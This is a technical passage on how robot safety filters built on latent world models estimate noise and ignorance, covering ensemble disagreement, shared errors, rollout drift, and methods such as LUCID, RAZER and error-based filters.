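The members are most wrong in the last row, where the score is lowest. A score of 0.029 is roughly what a transition would get if each member had learned it from nine independent observations. The variance of the means is 1 in every row, so Plan2Explore's score would be the same throughout.

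Evidence of disagreement adds up across dimensions. If ten latent numbers all behave as in the second row, the JRD is back near its maximum of 0.693, but if they all behave as in the third row, it reaches only 0.25. If noisy recordings have already raised the threshold, the JRD for such a push could stay below it.

Members do not always make this mistake. They may also memorise a handful of recordings, which makes their predicted variance too small and the JRD too high. But Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that the usual Gaussian loss can keep a network from correcting its errors even when it has plenty of data. With predicted variance $v$, the gradient that corrects the mean is

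$$
\frac{\mu-y}{v}.
$$

If the predicted variance $v$ is 0.01 while the gripper approaches a block and 1 when it makes contact, an error of the same size counts a hundred times less at contact. The network therefore improves mostly where it is already accurate, and the predicted variance stays high elsewhere.

Seitzer and colleagues used a Gaussian loss to train a network on a simple sine curve with a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still fitted part of the curve badly and modelled the error as noise. A network trained on squared error alone fitted the whole curve in a hundred thousand updates. In a data set of sliding objects, the Gaussian loss gave too little weight to the most important points, which captured physical interactions. UNISafe's ensemble trains with the same type of loss, and errors during contact would harm a Jenga filter most.

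To fix this, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by $v^\beta$ and treat that factor as a constant in the gradient. The correction to the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/v^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, which generally worked best in their experiments, the contact error in the example counts ten times less instead of a hundred times less. With $\beta=1$, the correction is the same as with squared error, but the network still predicts a variance. This weighting helps members fit difficult transitions, but it can't make up for missing data on pushes that nobody has tried.

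A different loss can cause the opposite fault. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines RWM-U, an ensemble world model for a four-legged robot. The loss in its code is the squared error of a random sample from each member's forecast. On average this error is $(y-\mu)^2+v$, which is lowest at $v=0$, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero whatever the real noise is. RWM-U does not use this variance in its penalty, but a JRD computed from it would count even tiny disagreements as ignorance. Designers should therefore check the members' noise estimates against real outcomes before relying on the JRD.

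### Errors that all members share

Members can also agree on a wrong answer without predicting much noise. Suppose they all learned from the same straight pulls, and the tower stayed up each time. Since they have the same architecture, they may all extrapolate the same way and wrongly predict that the tower will stay up after a sideways push. The JRD and the variance of the means are then both close to zero.

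Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that any method that measures only the variation between predictions misses this shared error. They trained an ensemble on a curve with two parts, one that oscillated rapidly with almost no noise and one that was simple but noisy. On the oscillating part, regularisation (the constraints that keep a network from fitting its data too closely) stopped the ensemble members from learning the curve. The members overestimated the noise there but still disagreed little.

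Jiménez and colleagues add that disagreement among ensemble members trained on the same recordings also misses part of the variation, because it reflects only the randomness of training and not how much the result would change with different recordings. To measure both sources of variation, they drew 20 data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Ordinary ensembles of ten and bootstrapped ensembles both underestimated the variation among these networks.

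It is less clear how much this omission matters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also concludes that ensembles capture only the part of ignorance that comes from randomness in training, but it finds that this part appears to be the larger one, which would explain why ensembles work well in practice. That finding concerns variation between trained models, so it does not apply to errors that all the models share.

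Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the ignorance score as a lower bound and checking for shared error on held-out data. For a robot, the check compares the average forecast with recorded outcomes. It can show that a filter's ensemble has not learned some of the recorded contacts, but it will miss an error on sideways pushes if the held-out recordings contain none.

Ensemble members are more likely to share errors if they share parts of their networks or starting parameters. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared image classifiers that began from random parameters with an ensemble of three that began from the same pretrained network. The pretrained ensemble gave much smaller estimates of ignorance and separated noise from ignorance less well. UNISafe's members start from different random parameters,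 which helps, but they all receive their states from one frozen encoder.

RWM-U's five members share most of their network, so they can disagree only about what the shared part passes on. Singh found that their disagreement still ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for 100-step forecasts. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the members' average, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated Gaussian forecast.

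A single calibrated threshold cannot correct this understatement, because it changes with forecast length. The code gives all members the same averaged state at every step, so their earlier differences do not carry over. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33 percent. These figures come from one robot with one gait, and the model predicts measured joint and body states, not a latent encoded from images.

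### Familiar transitions in a wrong rollout

A related problem in RSSMs is that a rollout can reach the wrong state and then continue through transitions well covered by the ensemble's training data. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task they trained five RSSMs with Gaussian latents and five with categorical latents, using different random seeds.

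As in UNISafe, a separate ensemble of five networks, trained with a Gaussian loss, predicted the next latent state. The disagreement score was a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like the JRD, compares whole forecasts and not just their means.

To find the true error, Berger and colleagues trained an extra decoder that turns a latent state into body positions. They used the RSSM to predict 50 steps, repeated the same actions in the simulator from the same starting position, and measured the average distance between the predicted and real positions. For each trained model, they treated the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar, and ran ten rollouts from each.

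In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of rollouts from familiar starts, while the position error kept growing. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts, although their error also grew. Both types of RSSM behaved this way.

The decoder is unlikely to be the cause. When the model received a new image at every step and predicted only one step ahead, its decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. Part of the initial fall in disagreement may come from selecting states for their extreme scores, since such states tend to be followed by less extreme ones, but this does not explain why the error grew while disagreement stayed low.

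Berger and colleagues suggest that an RSSM draws its rollouts towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data. When they plotted the rollouts in two dimensions, unfamiliar ones joined the common paths, but an ensemble that predicted body positions directly became unstable from an unfamiliar start. Because the comparison is qualitative, they treat the plots as observations rather than proof.

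The ensemble can score every transition correctly and still miss the error, because its score measures how familiar the next transition is from the imagined state, not whether the robot would really be in that state. In the Jenga example, an imagined tower might straighten up a little at each step after a bad push. Once it is upright, the ensemble has plenty of data on what happens next, so its members agree.

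UNISafe can still detect an impossible jump, because one score above the threshold counts as a failure even if every later transition is familiar. A slow drift is more dangerous, because the error can become large over 30 steps without any single transition scoring above the threshold. New camera images correct the robot's current state during operation, but not the safety values the filter learned from long rollouts.

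Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter assumes a familiar starting state. From an unfamiliar one, it may behave unpredictably or choose overconfident actions.

Berger and colleagues trace the problem to how such latent models learn their dynamics, so they suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve it. They suggest changing the structure of the latent space, the type of latent, or the inference, for example along the lines Becker and Neumann explored. This is a hypothesis, since Berger and colleagues tested neither a different uncertainty score nor any of these changes. Singh's result with separate rollouts suggests that a score accumulated over a rollout might detect some slow drifts, but it would still miss a drift in which every transition has almost no disagreement.

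### Disagreement under random actions

A filter relies on disagreement most when the robot does something unusual. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well disagreement ranks prediction errors in this case, using the simulated cheetah. The test used five PreJEPA predictors, trained separately but sharing one frozen image encoder. They predict image features directly and have no sampled latent, so they are not RSSMs, but their shared encoder setup is similar to UNISafe's.

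Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. The correlation was 0.027 under random actions, indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

This result suggests that a filter could fail, but does not show that it would. A correlation among random actions measures whether disagreement picks out the worst of them. A filter only has to separate unfamiliar actions from familiar ones, and it could still do so if all the random actions scored above the threshold. But if some score below it, the result gives no reason to expect those to be the harmless ones.

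Vakalis then combined disagreement with a measure of how far the model's features lie from the training data:

$$
C=\tfrac12\,U_{\text{pct}}+\tfrac12\,S .
$$

$U_{\text{pct}}$ is the percentile of the disagreement and $S$ is the distance-based score. For PreJEPA, combining them raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024 over disagreement alone. Including distance makes sense because ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer in places far from any recording.

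The improvement did not carry over to other models. With the same equal weights, the combination lowered the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without a task. Distance alone did much worse, at 0.521 and 0.140. Vakalis therefore recommends using disagreement by default to rank errors and retesting any distance term on each new type of model. Distance would not solve the problem in *Biased Dreams* either, because the states there end up close to the training data.

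Vakalis also looked for the drift Berger and colleagues describe. PreJEPA's predicted futures moved towards the training data, but the full pattern Vakalis had specified in advance did not appear. It is still unknown whether RSSMs are unusual in this respect.

### A test with known noise and known gaps

In ordinary recordings, nobody knows how noisy a transition is, so it is hard to tell whether a score misses real ignorance. In experiments on classifiers, De Jong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing one cause at a time. They train on 1 to 100 percent of the data, which should change only the ignorance score, and then replace a growing share of the labels with random ones, which should change only the noise score.

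None of the methods in De Jong and colleagues' main comparison passed fully. In a later test on ImageNet, an ensemble's ignorance score based on the entropy split changed with the amount of data and hardly responded to label noise, but the noise score also changed with the amount of data. De Jong and colleagues also argue that the correlation Mucsányi and colleagues found between the two scores does not by itself show a failure, since the real noise and ignorance may be correlated too.

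A researcher could adapt this procedure to a latent world model with a simulator such as the one for the car:

1. Divide the map into a quiet half and a noisy half, and add a random disturbance of known size to every turn in the noisy half. Repeat the experiment with several sizes.
2. Leave one region of each half out of the recordings. This gives quiet and noisy transitions both with and without data, so noise and missing data do not always occur together.
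3. Train the world model, freeze its encoder and train the ensemble. Then add 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the missing recordings, retraining the ensemble from the beginning each time. Keep the number of updates the same, so that members with less data are not also undertrained.
4. Compute both scores on the same test transitions after every change. Replay each test action many times in the simulator and encode the resulting images, which gives the true mean and variance of the next latent.
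5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, and again with a world model retrained at each step.

As the missing recordings are added back, the ignorance score should fall in the regions they cover, while the noise score should stay near the true variance. When the disturbance grows, the noise score should rise and the ignorance score should stay the same. This last expectation doesn't hold for the variance of the means when data are limited, because the variance of the means, unlike the JRD, then also rises with noise.

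De Jong and colleagues combine the four requirements into one error. With $a$ for the noise score, $e$ for the ignorance score, $s$ for the size of the disturbance and $n$ for the amount of data, a version for this test is

$$
\text{error}=\tfrac14\Big[\big(1-\rho(a,s)\big)+\big(1-\rho(e,-n)\big)+|\rho(a,n)|+|\rho(e,s)|\Big],
$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Zero is a perfect result. A score that simply added noise and ignorance together could meet the first two requirements, but it would fail the last two.

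Correlations do not show the size of an effect, so a second measure is useful. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) takes the percentage rise in the ignorance score when label noise is added and divides it by the percentage rise in the noise score. If the added noise doubles the noise score and raises the ignorance score by 40 percent, the ratio is 0.4. Values above 0.3 count as substantial contamination, although that threshold comes from image classification and may not suit a world model.

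The true mean from the simulator also shows why a score is low:

| Ignorance score | Noise score | Error of the average forecast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the true variance | Large | The ensemble recognises its ignorance |
| Low | Far above the true variance | Large | Members count their errors as noise |
| Low | Close to the true variance | Large | Members share a wrong answer |
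| Low | Close to the true variance | Small | The ensemble has learned the transition |

One-step tests cannot detect the drift described in *Biased Dreams*. To detect it, the researcher would also have to run imagined rollouts as long as those used to train the filter, repeat their actions in the simulator, and check whether the score crosses the threshold before the position error becomes dangerous.

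## What should a safety filter do about the noise that remains?

An ignorance score should stay low for a well-practised pull, even if one pull in ten brings the tower down, so it does not flag this danger. The safety value can also miss it, because the standard formula averages over the next states that the model predicts. If the value is 0.8 when the tower stands and −1 when it falls, the average is $0.9\times0.8-0.1\times1=0.62$, so the filter lets the pull through. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that UNISafe guards only against expected violations.

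Sometimes another sensor or a quick test reveals the cause of the noise. Otherwise, a designer can plan for the worst plausible outcome, give noise and ignorance separate weights in the planner, or make the filter react to every prediction error, whatever its cause.

### Noise that a better sensor would remove

A different sensor can make some of the noise predictable. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. They trained one Dreamer world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, then built a latent safety filter in each. The task policy left the pan where it was. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter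 failed in 85 percent.

Kim and colleagues estimated what share of the uncertainty about the safety label each camera's encoded images remove. Colour images removed about 22 percent, infrared images 80 percent, and both together 85 percent. A simple classifier on the colour images reached 87 percent accuracy, but only 63 percent balanced accuracy.

The robot may not need the infrared camera after training. In another version, the model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the filter still couldn't determine exactly how hot the wax was, because colour images don't contain that information. It intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps without learning when it becomes necessary.

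In other cases the camera records the cause but the encoder drops it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that a second encoder can recover such information, but not anything missing from the observation itself. It compares three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier on top of the frozen world model, in the training of the world model, or in a separate encoder beside it. For each, it counts the safe transitions that fall into the same small region of latents and actions as an unsafe transition, because a filter that makes one decision per region must refuse them all to block the unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder had the smallest share of such transitions. With the same limit on accepted failures, its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

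### Hidden properties and fresh randomness

Some hidden causes stay the same for a whole episode. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The camera showed spills, but it did not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used data from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

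A full bottle stays full until the robot pours it, whereas the steering of Seo and Bajcsy's car flips at random at every step. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the outcome of an action varies between episodes with variance $\sigma_b^2$, because of a hidden property, and varies within an episode with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, because of fresh randomness. If both are Gaussian, the variance of the next outcome after $n$ observations in the same episode is

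$$
\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_b^2}+\frac{n}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{-1}.
$$

With $\sigma_b^2=4$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2=1$, the variance is 5 at the start, 1.8 after one observation and about 1.24 after four. It never falls below 1, however many observations the robot makes.

All of this counts as noise before the episode begins, because recordings of other bottles don't show what is in this one. Ensemble members that have learned how often bottles are full will make similar predictions, so the disagreement score can be low even when the robot still has something to learn about this bottle. Engineers can estimate the two variances by repeating an action several times per episode and comparing the spread within episodes with the spread between them.

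If the hidden property causes most of the remaining noise, the robot can weigh the bottle or tug gently at the block before it commits to a risky action. The test must be safe, and a sensor must be able to detect its result. A robot with only a camera may learn nothing from shaking an opaque bottle. A standard safety filter does not plan such tests, because it only accepts or replaces the actions the task policy proposes.

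Without the missing information, a filter can reduce spills only by also refusing harmless pours. Kim and colleagues calibrated both rice filters on the 50 recorded spills, aiming to accept at most about 12 percent of pours that would spill. To meet that target, the colour-only filter had to refuse any pour with a predicted spill probability above 2 percent, and the filter with touch any pour above 24 percent. Rice spilled in 14 percent of the full-bottle trials with each filter. When the bottle was empty, the filter with touch allowed 60 percent of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18 percent.

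### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

When neither a sensor nor a test helps, the filter can look for actions that stay safe even if the random part goes badly. Seo and Bajcsy developed a method that does this, called LUCID (Latent-space Uncertainty-Calibrated In-distribution Disturbance). Their car with the unreliable steering has to avoid a round obstacle. Turning away looks safe on average, but if the steering flips, the car turns towards the obstacle. Driving straight past is safer because there is no turn to reverse.

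LUCID replaces the average in the safety value with the worst forecast from a set of plausible ones:

$$
V_{\text{rob}}(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a\ \min_{\tilde p\,\in\,\mathcal F(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde p}\big[V_{\text{rob}}(s')\big]\Big\}.
$$

The set $\mathcal F(s,a)$ contains alternatives $\tilde p$ to the RSSM's own forecast $p$ that meet two conditions:

$$
\mathrm{KL}\big[\tilde p\,\|\,p\big]\le\epsilon_{\text{KL}},\qquad
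P_{z'\sim\tilde p}\big(g(z')>\epsilon_{\text{OOD}}\big)\le\alpha .
$$

The first condition describes a "KL ball", which contains every forecast within a KL divergence of $\epsilon_{\text{KL}}$ from the original. For a categorical forecast, making an outcome of probability $q$ certain takes a divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ nats. For a slip that happens in one pull out of ten, this is about 2.3 nats, so with a radius of 2.3 the filter has to plan as if the block will slip. For an outcome with a probability of one in ten thousand, it is 9.2 nats. A ball of radius 2.3 therefore excludes the forecast that makes this outcome certain, although it may still contain forecasts that make it more likely. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, a radius of $\epsilon_{\text{KL}}$ lets the mean shift by up to $\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{KL}}}$.

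The second condition limits how much probability $\tilde p$ can put on latents unlike any in the training data. A separate network computes the score $g$ by estimating how dense the training latents are in each part of the space. A latent can be likely under the RSSM's forecast without matching any physically possible situation. Without the second condition, a search for the worst case would find such latents and make almost every action look dangerous.

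Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. They use the highest score in each trajectory, whereas UNISafe ignores a small share of the highest scores. Each limit therefore holds for every step of a new trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided the trajectory comes from the same source as the held-out ones. For the car, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the calibration set has 1,000 trajectories. As with UNISafe, the score is not guaranteed to reject unfamiliar latents.

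A latent with a thousand numbers allows too many alternative forecasts to check them all. LUCID instead trains a "disturbance" network to change the parameters of the RSSM's forecast so as to lower the safety value, with penalties for exceeding either limit. A safety policy learns actions that raise the value despite these changes. Training the two against each other approximates the worst case but may not find it. If the disturbance network learns poorly, the filter will miss some dangers.

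### Tests against known and unknown disturbances

For the car, Seo and Bajcsy could calculate which states are safe under the worst disturbance. They compared LUCID with filters that use the same world model but handle its randomness differently. Besides the flipped steering, they tested a continuous disturbance that changed the car's velocity by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. The car's normal speed was 1 metre per second. Half of the 1,000 test drives would have failed under the worst disturbance without a filter.

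| How the filter handles random outcomes | Failed drives, flipped steering | Failed drives, continuous disturbance | Safe states flagged, continuous disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 11.4% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Worst of ten samples | 6.1% | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 6.2% | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| LUCID | 3.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

Both limits on the disturbance proved necessary. Without the density condition, LUCID flagged 38 percent of the safe states with flipped steering and 76 percent with the continuous disturbance. Doubling the calibrated KL radius raised the share of safe states flagged with the continuous disturbance from 2.3 to 73 percent, and halving the radius made the filter miss 27 percent of the unsafe states instead of 7 percent.

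In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilts a block so that a second block slides onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block vary between runs, and the robot does not receive their values. Each figure below comes from 2,000 runs with one of two task policies.

| Filter | Dreamer policy: success / failure | Imitation policy: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
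| Average outcome | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| Worst of ten samples | 46% / 50% | 46% / 48% |
| LUCID without the density condition | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

Random sampling helps little here, probably because ten samples seldom include a bad outcome that matters when so many different things can happen.

Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations with 20 different sets of physical properties each. Without a filter, only 10 demonstrations avoided failure under all 20 sets, compared with 11 with the averaging filter and 77 with LUCID. However, LUCID raised the completion rate only from 33 to 34 percent. It mostly turned failures into unfinished runs, which rose from 20 to 55 percent.

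Part of this caution may come from how LUCID models a hidden property. The block's friction stays the same throughout a run, but the disturbance can choose a new worst case at every step. The filter may therefore guard against a block that sticks now and slides a moment later, which cannot happen. The filter might block fewer safe actions if the disturbance had to keep the same choice for the whole run, although the experiments do not test this.

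In the hardware test, a robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without letting it fall or flip over. Seo and Bajcsy changed the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape, and replayed 50 recordings on all three surfaces. LUCID lowered the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

They also used LUCID to choose between actions. A large pretrained robot policy proposed eight short action sequences, and the world model imagined each one under the learned disturbance. Executing the sequence with the best predicted outcome raised the success rate from 35 to 70 percent. With ordinary rollouts, the same procedure did not improve on the policy alone. Each method had only 20 trials, so the rise amounts to seven more successes.

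### Can LUCID trust the RSSM's forecast?

LUCID assumes that the RSSM's predicted distribution reflects the real disturbances. This is doubtful because Becker and Neumann found that RSSM training can inflate the noise.

If the RSSM predicts twice the true standard deviation everywhere, the same KL radius lets the disturbance shift the mean twice as far. Calibration partly corrects this, because the observed latents then lie fewer predicted standard deviations from the mean, which tends to produce a smaller radius. It cannot correct an error that differs from place to place. A few transitions with overly narrow forecasts can produce the highest scores in their trajectories and so enlarge the radius for all the others. The filter then becomes even more cautious where the forecast is already too wide.

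The car experiments are reassuring on this point because the true answer is known. Seo and Bajcsy also reversed the disturbance's goal so that it helped the robot, which should give the safety values of a car whose steering always works. Those values separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.92 when the filter averaged over outcomes. Taking the best of ten samples did as well as reversing the goal. The results suggest the set of plausible forecasts included both directions of the turn, but results from a simulated car are weak evidence about calibration in a complicated contact task.

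LUCID can also help when the environment is not random. In a version of the block task with fixed physical properties, success with the Dreamer policy rose to 81 percent with LUCID, compared with 60 percent with the averaging filter. The remaining uncertainty came from small differences that the images did not show clearly and from errors in the world model. LUCID guards against both as long as the real next state lies within the calibrated set.

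An outcome the model never learned to represent may lie outside the set. If nobody recorded a sideways push, LUCID searches for the worst case around a forecast that may be completely wrong. For the block task, Seo and Bajcsy therefore also trained a five-member ensemble and included its JRD in the safety margin, as UNISafe does. The filter then avoids situations the model is ignorant of, as it would any other hazard, and plans for the noise that remains.

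### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

The idea of treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently in a planner is older than latent safety filters like UNISafe. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, reissued a conference paper from 2022 about a planner called RAZER. It uses an ensemble of networks that predict the robot's state directly, not a latent encoded from images. For every candidate action sequence, the planner adds up

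$$
\text{task cost}+w_A\sum_t\sqrt{A_t}-w_E\sum_t\sqrt{E_t}+w_S\sum_t\mathbf 1\big[P_t(\text{violation})>\delta\big].
$$

$A_t$ is the average noise variance that the members predict at step $t$. $E_t$ is the disagreement between their means plus the disagreement between their variances. The last term penalizes every step at which the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region is above $\delta$. This probability is computed from the whole forecast, because a violation does the same damage whether noise or ignorance caused it.

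The minus sign makes the planner seek out situations the model is ignorant about, which is useful while the robot is still collecting data. A safety filter in normal operation needs the opposite sign, so that the robot avoids those situations. In both cases the robot should avoid dangerous noise, since repeating a dangerous action with random outcomes teaches it little.

In one test, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges, and strong winds blew at random across the shortest. A planner that only averaged the predicted cost reached the other side in 58 percent of 50 runs. Adding a penalty on noise, with the same learned model, raised success to as much as 96 percent, but too high a penalty made the agent move very slowly. In another test, a robot arm learned to slide a box across the table and lift it only where its grip was reliable, which kept the rate of dropped boxes below 20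 percent. That test used copies of the simulator instead of a learned ensemble, so it shows that penalising noise can help but not that the planner can measure it.

A penalty on noise can also discourage the robot from a practised pull whose slips do no harm. A limit on the probability of a violation suits a filter better because it counts only outcomes that enter a forbidden region. But if the limit applies to each step separately, the risk builds up over many steps. A 1 percent chance of failure at each of 30 independent steps gives a 26 percent chance of at least one failure.

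*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* introduces a more recent method, UPSi. It represents future outcomes as reachable sets, which are meant to contain the states the robot could end up in, and keeps its predictions within the "certain set" mentioned earlier. On standard benchmarks, UPSi made exploration substantially safer than earlier predictive filters that used neural networks, and the agents performed about as well as ordinary model-based ones.

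### Reacting to every observed error

A filter can also skip the separation and measure how wrong the world model has been in the last few moments. Cao and Bansal do this with the distance between the predicted and the observed latent, $e_t=\|\hat z_t-z_t\|$. Their filter then searches for the lowest safety value near the next prediction:

$$
\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\,\le\, r_{t+1}}V(z),\qquad r_{t+1}=\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max}).
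$$

Here $q_{t+1}$ is a quantile of the errors so far, and the filter adjusts it by the same rule as ACoFi. The cap $q_{\max}$ comes from held-out recordings and keeps the search close to the prediction. At the start of a run there are no errors yet, so the filter uses the full cap.

The method can detect changes that an ensemble cannot. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The JRD did not rise, because the latent states and actions resembled those in training and the ensemble members still predicted the old outcome. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that the car hit when using the other filters.

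Cao and Bansal then tested the method on a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They ran 480 replays of recorded successes and failures, under normal conditions, with a sudden forceful throw, or with images that arrived ten steps late. The new filter prevented many of the recorded failures in all three conditions. UNISafe did well with the forceful throw, which was unfamiliar. With late images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

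In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, the new filter had the fewest failures when the world model was undisturbed. It had the highest success rate when the time step was changed or the images arrived late. However, more runs remained unfinished because the task policy had not learned how to continue after the filter moved the arm. Because it searches for the lowest value, the filter needs about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but this fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

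The method comes with a guarantee about the errors, but it is weak for short runs. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of $T$ steps at which the error exceeds the search radius is at most

$$
\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.
$$

For a ten-second run with the hardware test's settings, the bound comes to 56 percent and holds with a probability of at least 75 percent. It also covers only errors in the latent space, so it does not limit how often the robot fails.

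### The cost of persistent noise

Cao and Bansal's disturbances made the world model systematically wrong, so extra caution was justified. Their experiments do not measure the downside of staying cautious when the model is right and the environment is noisy, but a calculation gives a rough idea of its size.

Suppose a Gaussian latent has 32 numbers, each with a noise standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the model has learned this noise perfectly. The predicted and the observed latent are then independent samples from the same distribution, and the typical distance between them is

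$$
\sqrt{2\times32}\,\sigma=8\sigma .
$$

This distance comes from small differences in all 32 numbers. But the search can move the whole radius in the one direction that lowers the safety value most. It then reaches a state eight standard deviations away in that direction, which random noise would almost never produce. The cap does not prevent this if the calibration recordings contain the same noise.

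Rare noise causes the opposite problem. Cao and Bansal let one error in five exceed the radius in their experiments. If a pull takes a few steps of a 100-step Jenga recording and the block slips in one pull out of ten, a slip produces a large error in about one step in a thousand. These errors hardly affect the radius, so they don't make the filter any better at handling the next slip. A single slip raises the quantile by only four percentage points, so it still falls among the ordinary small errors.

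Dividing each error by the noise the model predicts for that transition would make the filter less sensitive to noise the model has already learned. A tomato that always bounces would then no longer trigger the filter, but an unexpected change in speed still would. But this correction needs a reliable noise estimate. If the estimate from the ensemble or the RSSM includes the model's own errors, dividing by it hides those errors again, and the filter loses the advantage of measuring errors directly.
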